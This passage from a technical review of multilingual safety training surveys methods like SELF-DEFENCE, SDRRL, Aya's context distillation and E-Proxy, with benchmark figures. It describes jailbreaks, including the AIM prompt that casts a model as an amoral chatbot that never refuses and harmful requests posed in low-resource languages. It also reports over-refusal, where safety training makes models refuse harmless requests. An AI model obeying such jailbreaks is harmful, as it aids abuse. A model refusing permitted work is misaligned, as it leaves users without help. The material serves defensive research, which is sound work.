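Training also lowered Llama's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 84.0% to 68.5%. The team suspects that the causes were the quality of the general instruction data and the strong effect of fine-tuning on the weights. Qin and colleagues' on-policy method avoided such losses on their own maths test, so it is reasonable to try MSafeTemp's prompts with a training signal from the model itself instead of Gemma's answers.

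Pairing each prompt with an English equivalent would take some extra work, because MSafeTemp does not supply the pairs. Gemma chooses most fills separately in each language, so a Swahili prompt and an English prompt from the same template may name different crimes or targets. Developers would have to translate each Swahili prompt into English, or translate only its fills and put them into the English template. Localised prompts need a full translation because their wording changes too.

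### Mixing harmful, harmless and borderline prompts

A sensible training set pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones of the same form and length in every target language. Neuwinger and colleagues found that in their own data, short requests beginning with "Write" or "Explain" were nearly always paired with refusals, so they added short harmless requests to keep the model from treating the form itself as a reason to refuse. Local names need the same balance, because if they appear mostly in harmful prompts, a student may start refusing ordinary questions about local groups and events.

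The set should also include borderline prompts, because they give the student practice in helping while leaving out dangerous details. The teacher's own answers have to show that behaviour, so developers should check them before training. An incorrect "benign" label does less damage in self-distillation than in ordinary fine-tuning, because the student learns from the teacher's response and not from the label, but it can still distort the over-refusal score.

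No experiment here supports a particular ratio of harmless to harmful prompts. The DPO stage for Apertus 8B used 53,184 harmless pairs and 5,088 harmful ones, but the team did not choose that ratio. The fine-tuned model rarely gave unsafe answers, so few harmful prompts produced both a good and a bad answer to compare.

The team came closest to testing the mix when it trained the base version of Apertus 8B with and without general instruction data, then measured how often the model refused harmless requests placed inside jailbreak text. After fine-tuning, the model refused 20.4% of them with the general data and 18.0% without it. After DPO, it refused 11.7% with the general data and 16.8% without it. General data may therefore reduce these refusals once DPO is complete, but the comparison did not vary the balance between harmful and harmless safety prompts. One harmless counterpart for each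 harmful prompt is a reasonable starting point, and developers can add more in any language where refusals of harmless requests rise.

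## Translating the model's English answers into training examples

Once the prompts are ready in several languages, developers need safe answers to go with them. They can have the model answer in English, translate its answers, and fine-tune the model on the translations. They then only have to check each answer once, in English, before using it in any number of languages.

### An early version: SELF-DEFENCE

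Deng and colleagues tried this in 2023. In their method, SELF-DEFENCE, ChatGPT produced almost all of its own training data:

1. The team prepares a few English examples, each consisting of a request and an answer. Some requests are harmful and others are ordinary.
2. ChatGPT writes more English examples of both kinds.
3. ChatGPT translates each request and its answer into every target language.
4. The team fine-tunes ChatGPT on the examples in all the languages together.

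To create the harmful examples, the team told ChatGPT that it was helping to train a content filter, and asked it to invent inappropriate requests and explain in detail why each one was inappropriate. ChatGPT was therefore not responding to real requests, and its instructions established that each request was harmful before it wrote the answer. This was a kind of privileged context, because the fine-tuned model gets no such hint when a user sends it a similar request in Bengali.

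The dataset had 50 English examples, 15 harmful and 35 ordinary, and translation into nine languages brought the total to 500. After three passes through this data, ChatGPT's average rate of unsafe answers to MultiJail prompts in the nine languages fell from 10.19% to 3.95%. The team also tested the model with an English jailbreak called AIM in front of each prompt. AIM tells the model to play an amoral chatbot that never refuses. On these prompts, training reduced the unsafe rate from 80.92% to 60.00%.

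The team then varied the share of harmful examples in the training data. They measured safety on 30 MultiJail prompts per language. They measured usefulness on 180 questions from each of two general tests, XNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another) and X-CSQA (multiple-choice questions about common sense).

| Harmful examples in the training data | Safe answers, plain prompts | Safe answers, with AIM | XNLI accuracy | X-CSQA accuracy |
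|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82.33% | 37.00% | 40.00% | 53.33% |
| 30% | 93.00% | 34.00% | 40.00% | 42.78% |
| 70% | 95.33% | 69.00% | 31.67% | 50.00% |
| 100% | 97.67% | 83.67% | 23.33% | 47.22% |

Increasing the share of harmful examples in the training data from zero to 100% raised the average safety score from 59.67% to 90.67%, but lowered the average usefulness score from 46.67% to 35.28%. The team suspects that usefulness fell because most of the answers were just refusals with a brief explanation, and suggests using longer answers that try to talk the user out of the request. Most of the loss was on XNLI, where the score fell to 23.33%. Guessing among the three options would score about 33%, so the fine-tuned model had probably not just become worse at the task, but was refusing some questions or answering them in the wrong form.

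In the table, the 30% mix used in the main experiment did no better against AIM than training on ordinary examples alone. Both did better than the original ChatGPT, which answered safely 17.60% of the time on the full test. At that mix, the improvement against AIM therefore seems to have come from fine-tuning in general and not from the safety examples. The safety examples do appear to have helped with plain prompts.

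SELF-DEFENCE showed that a model could supply its own multilingual safety data. It did not show how much the translations contributed, because that would have required training another version on the English examples alone.

The "Self-Defense" in Qin and colleagues' later results is easily confused with SELF-DEFENCE, but it is a different method. It comes from *LLM Self Defense* (Phute, Helbling and colleagues, 2023) and involves no training or translation. After a model writes an answer, a second copy of the model reads it and judges whether it is harmful. This barely changed Qwen3 8B's failure rate on MultiJail, which went from 21.68% to 22.38%, but that result is not evidence about SELF-DEFENCE. Spelling doesn't reliably distinguish the two methods, because Deng and colleagues use both "defence" and "defense".

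### SDRRL step by step

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) presented a fuller version of the translation approach, called SDRRL, in *Enhancing Multilingual Capabilities of Large Language Models through Self-Distillation from Resource-Rich Languages*. SDRRL aims to improve a model's general ability in other languages, and they did not test it on safety. They mainly used LLaMA 2 7B and trained it for one target language at a time.

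SDRRL starts with English questions, which the team took from Alpaca, a collection of 52,002 instructions with reference answers. The model answers each question in English, and the team draws with equal probability from the model's answers and the reference answers. SDRRL is only partly self-distillation, because the reference answers did not come from the model being trained.

Next, a separate translation model, Meta's NLLB, translates the questions and answers into the target language. Automatic checks remove poor translations and text in the wrong language. The team then combines the English and translated versions in all four possible ways. Here is how that would work for an invented question about household safety, with Indonesian as the target language:

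| Question in | Answer in | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | Can I mix bleach and vinegar to clean my bathroom? | No. The mixture releases toxic chlorine gas. |
| Indonesian | English | Bolehkah saya mencampur pemutih dan cuka untuk membersihkan kamar mandi? | No. The mixture releases toxic chlorine gas. |
| English | Indonesian | Can I mix bleach and vinegar to clean my bathroom? | Tidak. Campuran itu melepaskan gas klorin yang beracun. |
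| Indonesian | Indonesian | Bolehkah saya mencampur pemutih dan cuka untuk membersihkan kamar mandi? | Tidak. Campuran itu melepaskan gas klorin yang beracun. |

The English-only pair helps preserve the model's English behaviour, and the Indonesian-only pair is what an Indonesian user should see. The two mixed pairs are meant to bring the model's internal representations of the two languages closer together. Zhang and colleagues found that SDRRL made answers in the wrong language less common, even though pairs like the second row, an Indonesian question with an English answer, train the model to switch languages. For example, LLaMA 2 answered a Hungarian question about the meaning of "DNA" in English before training and in Hungarian afterwards.

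The next step is code-switching, which means mixing languages within a sentence. If a word in a question appears in a bilingual dictionary, it has a 15% chance of being swapped for its translation. The English question above might become "Can I mix pemutih and vinegar to clean my bathroom?" The answers stay as they are, so the model never learns to write mixed sentences. This step could cause trouble for safety prompts because a dictionary may translate the wrong sense of a word, such as the photographic sense of "shoot".

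Finally, the team adds a small parallel corpus, with 1,000 sentences per language paired with their translations, and turns it into two kinds of exercise. In one, the model translates a sentence from or into English. In the other, it completes a sentence in the target language from its beginning. These exercises give the model some natural text in the target language, to counteract the awkward wording of the machine translations.

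Training uses ordinary supervised fine-tuning. For a question *x* and an answer *y* made up of tokens *y₁, y₂, …*, the cross-entropy loss is

*ℓ(x, y) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)*

The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to each token of the training answer. The data falls into six subsets: the four language combinations, the translation exercises and the completion exercises. SDRRL averages the loss within each subset *D_d* and adds up the averages:

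*L = Σ_d (1/|D_d|) Σ_(x,y) in D_d ℓ(x, y)*

The averaging gives a small subset the same weight as a large one. The exercises from the parallel corpus supply two of the six terms, though they come from only 1,000 sentence pairs.

### Which parts of SDRRL matter

Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and measured the effect. The understanding score in the table is accuracy on BELEBELE, a multiple-choice reading test. The writing score averages results for translation, summarisation and short answers to factual questions.

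| Version | Understanding, target languages | Understanding, English | Writing, target languages | Writing, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SDRRL | 50.58 | 66.29 | 28.24 | 31.69 |
| Without the two mixed-language combinations | 49.56 | 65.93 | 26.15 | 30.55 |
| Reference answers only, none from the model | 48.59 | 65.10 | 25.16 | 30.10 |
| Without the parallel corpus | 50.41 | 66.01 | 26.61 | 30.19 |
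| Without code-switching | 50.37 | 65.94 | 27.13 | 30.69 |
| Parallel corpus only | 41.25 | 61.61 | 17.89 | 22.28 |

Of the individual components, the model's own answers mattered most. Replacing them with reference answers lowered understanding by about 2 points and writing by about 3, and lowered both English scores. This is good evidence for self-distillation because the questions and the translator stayed the same. The parallel corpus and code-switching made little difference to understanding, but both helped with writing.

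The implications for safety in low-resource languages are less clear. Most of the 14 target languages were European, and the others were Indonesian, Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese. In a separate experiment on SeaLLM 7B, a model built for Southeast Asian languages, SDRRL outscored fine-tuning on English data alone by 2.68 points on BELEBELE in Indonesian, but by only 1.11 points in Khmer. Its Khmer score was 33.67%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

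### How SDRRL performs on safety

Qin and colleagues ran the missing safety test when they used SDRRL as a baseline for their own method. They trained on XSafety prompts and used GPT-4o for the translations. The table shows each model before and after SDRRL. The failure rates, which include invalid answers, are averages over ten languages. MMMLU tests general knowledge and MGSM tests school maths, both in many languages.

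| Model | MultiJail failures | PKU-SafeRLHF failures | MMMLU accuracy | MGSM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 22.03% to 11.18% | 21.88% to 14.34% | 32.05% to 27.11% | 10.95% to 11.75% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 21.21% to 12.61% | 15.82% to 7.70% | 48.17% to 34.28% | 56.04% to 42.65% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.26% to 16.25% | 19.70% to 15.30% | 58.26% to 57.34% | 63.89% to 58.58% |
| Qwen3 8B | 21.68% to 14.16% | 22.08% to 9.12% | 64.65% to 65.07% | 64.87% to 62.40% |

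All four models became safer on both tests. The team checked two of them on PKU-SafeRLHF with GPT-5.5 as the judge instead of GPT-4o, and both still improved. Qwen3 8B's failure rate fell from 17.15% to 4.61% and LLaMA 3 8B's from 12.17% to 3.10%. But SDRRL left more failures on MultiJail than Qin and colleagues' own method.

LLaMA 3 8B's improvement varied widely between languages and was not largest in the languages of the translated training answers. The training data contained no Swahili, yet the model's failure rate on Swahili MultiJail prompts fell from 69.52% to 28.25%, which accounts for almost half of its average improvement. Arabic and Bengali were in the training data, but the failure rate stayed at 11.43% in Arabic and fell only from 13.97% to 11.75% in Bengali.

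Qwen3 8B behaved more as one would expect. Its failure rate fell from 12.70% to 3.49% in Arabic and from 22.22% to 8.25% in Bengali. But in Javanese, which the training did not include, the rate rose from 19.68% to 28.57%. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the model's failure rate in Javanese fell from 18.00% to 8.40%, so the training did not consistently make it less safe in that language. Developers should still test every language they plan to support, because the average failure rate can fall even when the rate in one language rises.

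### What happened to general ability

General ability fell most in LLaMA 3 8B, which lost nearly 14 points on MMMLU, though some of that drop may not reflect lost knowledge. The model's score in Yoruba fell from 30.59% to 6.40%, far below the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option test, so it was probably failing to answer in the expected format.

The maths results suggest that the translated text was part of the problem. LLaMA 3 8B's MGSM score fell only from 78.80% to 77.60% in English, but it fell from 62.40% to 51.60% in French and from 38.40% to 9.20% in Bengali. In SDRRL, the English answers the model generates are in its own words, so training on them should change its English very little, but the Bengali answers are in the translator's words. Self-distillation is supposed to keep training text close to what the model would write anyway, and translation partly undoes this.

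A comparison with ordinary fine-tuning supports this explanation for LLaMA 3 8B. When Qin and colleagues trained that model on safe answers that GPT-4o had written in each language, its English maths score fell to 44.40%. But Qwen3 8B's English maths score, which was unusually low before training at 51.60%, rose to 76.00% with SDRRL and 92.80% with GPT-4o's answers.

Qwen3 8B also got worse in some languages, though its averages held steady. Its average MMMLU score rose slightly only because its Chinese score jumped from 58.27% to 72.64%; the average of the other 14 languages fell slightly. In German, its maths score fell from 80.80% to 59.20%.

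SDRRL was safer than training on GPT-4o's answers for some models and less safe for others. On MultiJail it did better for Qwen3 8B (14.16% against 17.08%) and much better for LLaMA 2 7B (11.18% against 26.03%), but worse for LLaMA 3 8B (12.61% against 8.48%) and slightly worse for Qwen2.5 7B. SDRRL also adds code-switching and the parallel corpus, so the two methods differ in more than the source of the answers.

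### What translation adds and what it costs

The main advantage of translation is that someone who reads only English can check what the model will learn, correct a bad answer, and pass the correction on to every language. If the model wrote its answers directly in Swahili and Bengali, that person would have to rely on translations or on other reviewers. Translated data also costs little to produce, because each new language needs only another run of the translator. Safe answers are also easier to translate than harmful prompts, since a refusal rarely contains anything a cautious translation model would decline to translate.

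The first problem is translationese, unnatural wording that follows the original language too closely. *Lost in Literalism* (2025) reports that expert translators found it in over 34% of the examples they sampled from widely used fine-tuning datasets. Models trained on such text learn to write the same way. When the researchers had language models polish the training examples or filter out the unnatural ones, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B produced more natural translations. These models were trained to translate, but safety training could well have the same effect, because refusals repeat a few stock phrases and an awkward one would appear often.

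An accurate translation can also be less useful than the original answer. Suppose an English answer to someone in crisis ends with 988, the American suicide helpline. A faithful Indonesian translation would give the same number, which would not help a reader in Jakarta. A refusal that sounds polite in English may sound cold or overly familiar in another language. Neuwinger and colleagues similarly note that machine translation of prompts does not supply local context. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model trained with SDRRL may follow English cultural practices and social norms when it answers in African languages.

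Finally, the results depend on the translator, which tends to be weakest in the languages that need the most help. Zhang and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with French instead of English as the source language. The average gain over ordinary fine-tuning fell from 6.29 to 2.94 points in understanding and from 5.31 to 1.77 in writing. They attribute this to LLaMA 2's weaker French and NLLB's poorer translations from French, but the experiment cannot separate the two effects. A single translation error can also turn a safe English answer into a dangerous training example, for instance by dropping the "not" from "do not mix these".

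Translation makes most sense when a good translator exists for a language that the model itself writes badly. Qwen3 8B in Swahili is an obvious candidate, since most of its failures there are garbled answers and a translator could give it proper Swahili to learn from. Qin and colleagues didn't test this idea, because their training data included no Swahili. After SDRRL, Qwen3 8B still failed on 77.14% of the Swahili prompts in MultiJail.

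## Having the model answer directly in the other language

A model can also write its safe answers directly in the target language, so they don't need translation. It might comply with a harmful request in Swahili, so developers add a cue to the prompt, such as a safety instruction or the same request in English. With the cue, the model is more likely to refuse in Swahili. Developers then remove the cue and fine-tune the model on the original Swahili prompt paired with the refusal.

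This is context distillation, which Askell, Bai and colleagues introduced in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) to give a model the benefits of a long prompt without having to include it every time. *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023) gives the loss for a cue *t*, a prompt *x* and an answer *y*:

*L = E_x [ D_KL( p_LM(y | t, x) ‖ p_CD(y | x) ) ]*

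Here *p_LM* is the original model, which sees the cue, and *p_CD* is the model in training, which does not. *D_KL*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much their probabilities differ. Training can only change one part of this divergence, the average of −log *p_CD(y | x)* over answers that the original model writes with the cue. That is the same cross-entropy loss that SDRRL uses, so ordinary fine-tuning on enough of these answers also works towards reducing the divergence. However, the model in training learns everything the cue changes, so if a safety instruction makes the original model lecture people, the new model will learn to lecture too.

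### Aya's safety distillation

*Aya Model* (Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues, 2024) extended context distillation to safety in many languages. Aya, also called Aya 101, is a 13-billion-parameter model that follows instructions in 101 languages. Before it had any safety training, human reviewers found that it gave harmful answers to 89–90% of harmful test prompts in English, Arabic and Hindi.

As a cue, the team used a short preamble to ask whether the request was harmful, list several kinds of harm, and tell the model to explain that it does not engage in such requests. With simpler instructions such as "Be harmless", the model was less reliable and sometimes refused but then helped anyway. Listing several kinds of harm also reduced the effect of a bad translation, such as "toxic" becoming "poisonous".

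Developers could simply leave such a preamble in place, but preambles can make a model refuse harmless requests. This one also raised the probability of toxic text about racial and gender groups by around 19% when the model completed open-ended sentences. The team therefore used it only to produce training data:

1. They collected 1,360 harmful prompts per language, 400 from AdvBench (a set of harmful instructions) and 960 from six XSafety categories. NLLB translated the prompts into languages that the datasets did not cover.
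2. Aya Beta, an early version of Aya, answered each prompt once, with the preamble translated into the same language.
3. Automatic filters removed about 3% of the answers because they were under 20 characters, over 1,000 characters or very repetitive.
4. The team removed the preamble and mixed the remaining examples into Aya's general training data, with a weight of 3%. The resulting model is called Aya Safe.

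This was not strictly self-distillation, because Aya Beta and Aya Safe were different models. The teacher's refusals often described it as a model trained by Cohere, so the team assumes that it learned to refuse from training data written by Cohere's Command model. Aya therefore shows how the procedure works, but not whether a model can learn from its own answers.

GPT-4 judged the answers to 120 held-out AdvBench prompts per language. The table gives the share of harmful answers. Its last two columns show Aya Safe with two weights for the safety data.

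| Language | Aya Beta | Aya Beta with preamble | Aya | Aya Safe, 0.5% | Aya Safe, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 85% | 8% | 83% | 4% | 1% |
| Chinese | 81% | 8% | 76% | 7% | 1% |
| Bengali | 78% | 8% | 88% | 10% | 3% |
| Hindi | 78% | 23% | 82% | 10% | 13% |
| Zulu | 60% | 14% | 65% | 26% | 3% |
| Scottish Gaelic | 69% | 28% | 71% | 31% | 10% |
| Average of 11 languages | 78% | 12% | 82% | 11% | 5% |

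Aya Safe did better without the preamble than its teacher did with it. This is surprising because the filters did not check for safety and some harmful answers probably stayed in the training data. The student may have learned the teacher's usual response without picking up the occasional harmful ones. But part of the training data also came from AdvBench, so the improvement might be smaller on unfamiliar kinds of requests.

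Zulu and Scottish Gaelic needed more safety data than the other languages. With safety data weighted at 0.5%, Aya Safe still gave harmful answers to 26% of Zulu prompts and 31% of Gaelic ones, compared with 4% of English ones.

Human reviewers confirmed the improvement in the three languages they checked, judging 4–11% of Aya Safe's answers harmful in each. Hindi had the highest rate, and reviewers described another 8% of its answers as harmless but nonsensical. GPT-4 agreed with the reviewers 93% of the time on average, though it slightly underestimated harm.

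The refusals were often repetitive, very apologetic and not specific to the request. The team suspects that such narrow training data also explains why Aya Safe scored 0.2 to 3.2 points lower than Aya on general benchmarks. Aya Safe was also slightly worse at recognising toxic text. On 200 ordinary prompts, human reviewers preferred Aya's answers 36% of the time and Aya Safe's 28%, and rated the rest as ties. Over-refusal does not seem to have been the main reason for this preference, since the team found only one arguably false refusal when they read Aya Safe's English and Turkish answers.

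### English as Defense Proxy

Aya's teacher received its cue in the target language. In *English as Defense Proxy*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) instead used English prompts to draw on a model's existing safety training. They first varied the prompt and answer languages separately and measured how often models without further training gave unsafe answers to MultiJail prompts. Here, "low-resource" means Bengali, Swahili and Javanese.

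| Prompt | Answer | Llama 3 8B, all languages | Llama 3 8B, low-resource | DeepSeek LLM 7B, all languages | DeepSeek LLM 7B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target language | Target language | 7.50% | 18.79% | 20.35% | 28.04% |
| English | Target language | 5.38% | 13.00% | 14.98% | 27.10% |
| Target language | English | 1.68% | 2.89% | 5.54% | 4.05% |

The language of the answer mattered more than the language of the prompt. Both models were fairly safe when answering low-resource-language requests in English, which fits Aziz and colleagues' finding that models often detect harm without refusing. An English prompt alone is therefore a weak safety cue when the model has to answer in a low-resource language.

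The team's training method, E-Proxy, uses 50 harmful English prompts from AdvBench. Each begins with an instruction such as "Please answer in Javanese", and the training answer is always the same refusal, translated into that language. With ten languages, this makes 500 examples.

After training, the rate of unsafe answers on MultiJail fell from 10.9% to 0.22% for Llama 3 and from 22.4% to 0.92% for DeepSeek. The test prompts were in the target languages, so refusals learned from English prompts carried over. But the judge only checked for unsafe content, so garbled answers could have been counted as safe.

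Training on translated prompts with the same refusals was nearly as safe as E-Proxy, with rates of 1.05% and 2.16%. The methods differed more in their effect on Llama 3's general ability. Its score on a multilingual knowledge test fell from 47.0% to 44.2% with E-Proxy, but to 25.2% with translated prompts. DeepSeek's score was almost the same with both methods (30.6% and 30.0%), so the benefit may depend on the model.

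The team offers two explanations for E-Proxy's results. English refusal words such as "sorry" appeared among Llama 3's top 40 next-token candidates about four times as often after an English prompt as after a prompt translated into a low-resource language. This is weak evidence, since an English prompt makes English words more likely in general. A training step on an English prompt also changed the model's weights less, which could help explain why Llama 3 kept more of its general ability.

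Like self-distillation, E-Proxy uses English to bring out caution the model already has. But the model does not write the training answers, and the English prompt stays in the training examples, whereas context distillation removes such cues. The usefulness tests were multiple-choice questions, so they do not measure whether E-Proxy makes a model refuse harmless requests.

Developers could turn E-Proxy into self-distillation by having the model write its own Javanese answer to the English prompt and then pairing that answer with the Javanese prompt. Off-policy Multilingual Self-Distillation generates its answers in much the same way.

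### Which language the model should reason in

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, so developers also have to choose the language of the reasoning. For most tasks, English works best. In *Language Matters*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) controlled the language of four models' reasoning by supplying its first words. On Swahili maths problems, the models averaged 57.4% when reasoning in English and 25.9% when reasoning in Swahili. In *GRPO Beyond English* (2026), models trained in several languages scored 6.6 points higher when the training rewarded reasoning in English instead of in the prompt's language.

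The reasoning language has a much smaller effect on safety. Tam and colleagues also translated 2,000 toxic prompts into seven languages, and the average failure rate was 7.2% with English reasoning and 7.9% with reasoning in the prompt's language. Most of that difference came from Russian. In Chinese, Japanese and Korean, English reasoning was slightly less safe.

One reason may be the mismatch *ACTR* describes between safe reasoning and unsafe answers. Researchers gave Qwen3 8B harmful prompts in six languages and replaced its reasoning with the reasoning it had produced for the English versions. Its average failure rate barely changed, from 16.09% to 16.03%. In a separate test, the model reasoned safely but answered unsafely on 13.97% of Nepali prompts and none of the English ones. Better English reasoning is therefore unlikely to close the gap by itself.

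A model can also reason well but write a poor answer. Qin and colleagues give an example in which a parent asks in Swahili about selling their daughter for sex. Before self-distillation, Qwen3 8B thought the question was about wedding money. Afterwards, it recognised the harm in its English reasoning but then wrote incoherent Swahili.

The main argument for reasoning in the target language is that users can read the reasoning. *MET* (2026) makes this case, but also reports that forcing Qwen3 4B to reason in the user's language lowered its score on a moral reasoning test by 2.17 points on average. Asking a model to reason in a particular language also may not be enough to make it do so. In *When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025), models reasoned in the requested language only 46% of the time with ordinary prompts. Stronger prompting raised this to 98%, but made the models less accurate.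 *Crosslingual On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026) describes a compromise, for reasoning problems rather than safety, in which the teacher sees a problem and its solution in English but reasons in the target language.

A small experiment suggests that target-language reasoning can help when a model already reasons in the user's language. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”*, Al Sahili fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 during a five-week project for BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses. GPT-4o mini translated the training data from STAR-1, a set of about 1,000 English examples that teach a model to reason about safety before it answers. The table gives the average share of safe answers in English, Thai, Spanish, French and Hindi on two sets of harmful prompts.

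| Training data | StrongREJECT | JBB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 57.0% |
| English only | 66.0% | 75.4% |
| Translated prompts, English reasoning | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| Translated prompts and reasoning | 82.6% | 84.2% |

Most of the improvement over English-only training came from translating the prompts, although Al Sahili emphasises the value of translating the reasoning. Translating the reasoning as well added only 2.1 points on StrongREJECT and 1.0 on JBB. It is hard to know whether these differences are more than chance without the number of test prompts or repeated runs. The model trained on translated reasoning often did better in English too, though the multilingual versions may simply have had more training examples. Results in Hindi did not always follow the overall pattern.

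The experiment covered one small model, and an automated judge scored the answers. The reasoning came from an existing dataset, so the experiment did not test self-distillation. For a model that normally reasons in English, such as Qwen3 8B, English reasoning followed by an answer in the target language is still the sensible starting point. For a model that reasons in the user's language, developers should try both.

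### Choosing between translated and direct answers

No experiment compares the two kinds of answer on their own. Off-policy Multilingual Self-Distillation was safer than SDRRL on MultiJail, but it also trains on token probabilities, so the direct answers may not be why it was safer.

Answering directly removes the translation step, but the teacher has to write a new answer in every language, and many languages need more tokens to say the same thing. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) reports that a limit of 768 tokens therefore cut off more answers in non-English scripts. A limit that works in English could leave many unfinished answers in a Bengali training set.

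Developers can choose between the two separately for each language.

| | Translated from English | Written directly in the target language |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Depends on the translator; the wording may be stiff or too literal | Depends on the model; natural in languages it writes well, garbled in others |
| Fidelity to the English answer | Usually close, including details that do not suit local readers | Looser; the model may comply where it would have refused in English |
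| Cost | Translating every answer, but people can review the originals once in English | Generating every answer separately, and finding reviewers for each language |
| Signs of failure | Literal phrases, words used in the wrong sense, a missing "not" | Repeated or unfinished text, replies in English, safe reasoning followed by a harmful answer |

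## Filtering the distilled answers

Some distilled answers will be bad, whether the model wrote them in the target language or a translator produced them from English. Developers can remove most of the bad ones with five checks. The safety check comes first because translated answers need it only once, in English.

| Check | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Answers that help with the harmful request | Harm in languages the safety classifier reads badly |
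| Language | Answers in English or a neighbouring language | Bad writing in the right language |
| Translation quality | Lost or garbled meaning | One wrong word that reverses the advice |
| Relevance | Nonsense, or a fluent answer to a different question | Awkward wording |
| Kind of refusal | Long discussions of dangerous subjects | Short refusals where the user needed a fuller answer |

### Removing unsafe answers

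In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) used context distillation with an instruction stating that the prompt was harmful and that the model should refuse. They trained only on answers that Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, labelled safe.

They also tried filtering without the instruction, keeping a prompt only if all five of the model's answers to it were safe. A prompt that the model answers safely with probability *α* is kept with probability *α⁵*, which is 59% when *α* is 0.9 but only 3% when *α* is 0.5. The filter therefore kept mostly prompts that needed no further training. Qwen3 8B's safety score, an average of three harmful-answer rates and one over-refusal rate, rose from 19.6% to 21.3%, where lower is better. With the instruction, it fell to 4.5%.

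A strict filter could also skew the data between languages. It would discard most of a weak teacher's Swahili answers and few of its French ones, leaving the student with the least data in the languages where it needs the most. Developers can avoid this by generating new answers for the rejected prompts and counting the examples that remain in each language.

### Checking the language and the translation

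In SDRRL, the translation method described earlier, Zhang and colleagues rejected translations that scored below 0.8 on a measure called CometKiwi and used CLD3, Google's language detector, to remove text in the wrong language. Their ablations did not test removing these filters, so how much they helped is unknown.

CometKiwi is a multilingual language model that was further trained to predict the ratings, from 0 to 100, that people had given to machine translations. It is reference-free, which means it needs no human translation for comparison. It takes the original text and the translation as input and outputs a number, normally between 0 and 1. A score of 0.8 therefore means a predicted rating of about 80, not an 80% chance that the translation is correct.

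*Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested this family of scores and found several weaknesses. CometKiwi is not given the intended target language, so a good Russian translation can pass when the target was Ukrainian, which is why SDRRL needs a separate language check. Empty translations also score above zero, averaging 0.315 from English into German and 0.537 from German into English. A cutoff of 0.8 would remove nearly all of these but also many ordinary translations, since a real online system averaged only 0.800 into German and 0.791 into Chinese.

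A single cutoff may also be stricter for some languages than for others. Human ratings averaged 84 for English-to-German translations and 51 for English-to-Gujarati ones, and a model trained on such ratings can learn to score translations lower because they are in Gujarati. Zouhar and colleagues' list of rated language pairs includes neither Swahili nor Javanese, so there is less reason to trust CometKiwi's scores for those languages. It would be safer to set a separate cutoff for each language after a fluent speaker has rated a sample.

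Scores also depend on the software version. With an old version of the program, a related score that does use a human reference rose from 0.862 to 0.911 on the same Chinese translations. Developers should keep the version fixed, or the same cutoff will let through different translations.

A translation quality score is a poor safety check, because a translation that is missing only a "not" might still score well. One precaution is to translate the answers back into English and repeat the safety check, though the second translation can introduce its own errors.

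Answers written directly in the target language have no English original, so CometKiwi does not apply to them. Filtering them relies more on the relevance check. Developers can discard any answer that would count as invalid in a safety test, including one that only asks the user to clarify.

### What happened with unfiltered answers

An answer can pass all four checks and still be a poor training example. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) identified this possibility in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, when they tried to copy the refusals of OpenAI's o1-mini into smaller models. "Response-based" means that the smaller models trained on o1-mini's finished text. They could not train on its token probabilities because OpenAI did not release them.

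The team gave o1-mini the roughly 28,000 XSafety prompts and trained Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B on its answers without filtering them for safety. o1-mini looked like a good teacher because it gave unsafe answers to only 3.1% of MultiJail prompts.

Training used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the model's original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. If *W₀* is one of the model's weight matrices, the new matrix is

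*W = W₀ + BA*

where *B* is tall and narrow and *A* is short and wide. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a correction of rank 16, *B* and *A* together hold about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in *W₀*. The team used rank 16 in all layers, trained about 0.5% of the parameters, and went through the data twice.

All three students gave more unsafe answers on MultiJail afterwards. The team then had another model, Gemma 3 12B, sort o1-mini's answers into three groups:

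- **Simple refusals (57.2%)** decline directly or avoid discussing the sensitive subject in depth.
- **Boundary answers (33.1%)** are safe but come close to harmful material, usually by discussing the subject at length.
- **The rest (9.7%)** fit neither description, and include unsafe and invalid answers.

The table compares the untrained students with versions trained on all the answers and on simple refusals alone. The maths test is GSM8K.

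| Student | Unsafe: untrained | All answers | Simple refusals | Maths: untrained | All answers | Simple refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 11.96% | 60.58% | 52.99% | 55.34% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.03% | 92.12% | 87.49% | 87.72% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% | 70.43% | 62.62% | 61.49% |

The increase for Llama was not statistically significant. In three of four training runs on all the answers, Llama's unsafe rate was slightly below 12.5%, but its share of safe answers also fell from 77.3% to about 71% because more answers were invalid. Gemma and Qwen got worse in all five of their runs.

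Part of Qwen's increase may come from better Swahili. Before training, 87% of its Swahili answers were invalid. After training, that share fell by about 10 points, and the unsafe share rose by a similar amount. Better Swahili cannot explain Gemma's result, since Gemma's unsafe rate also rose from 2.9% to 16.9% in Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese. The unsafe rates here leave out invalid answers, which is one reason they are lower than Qin and colleagues' failure rates.

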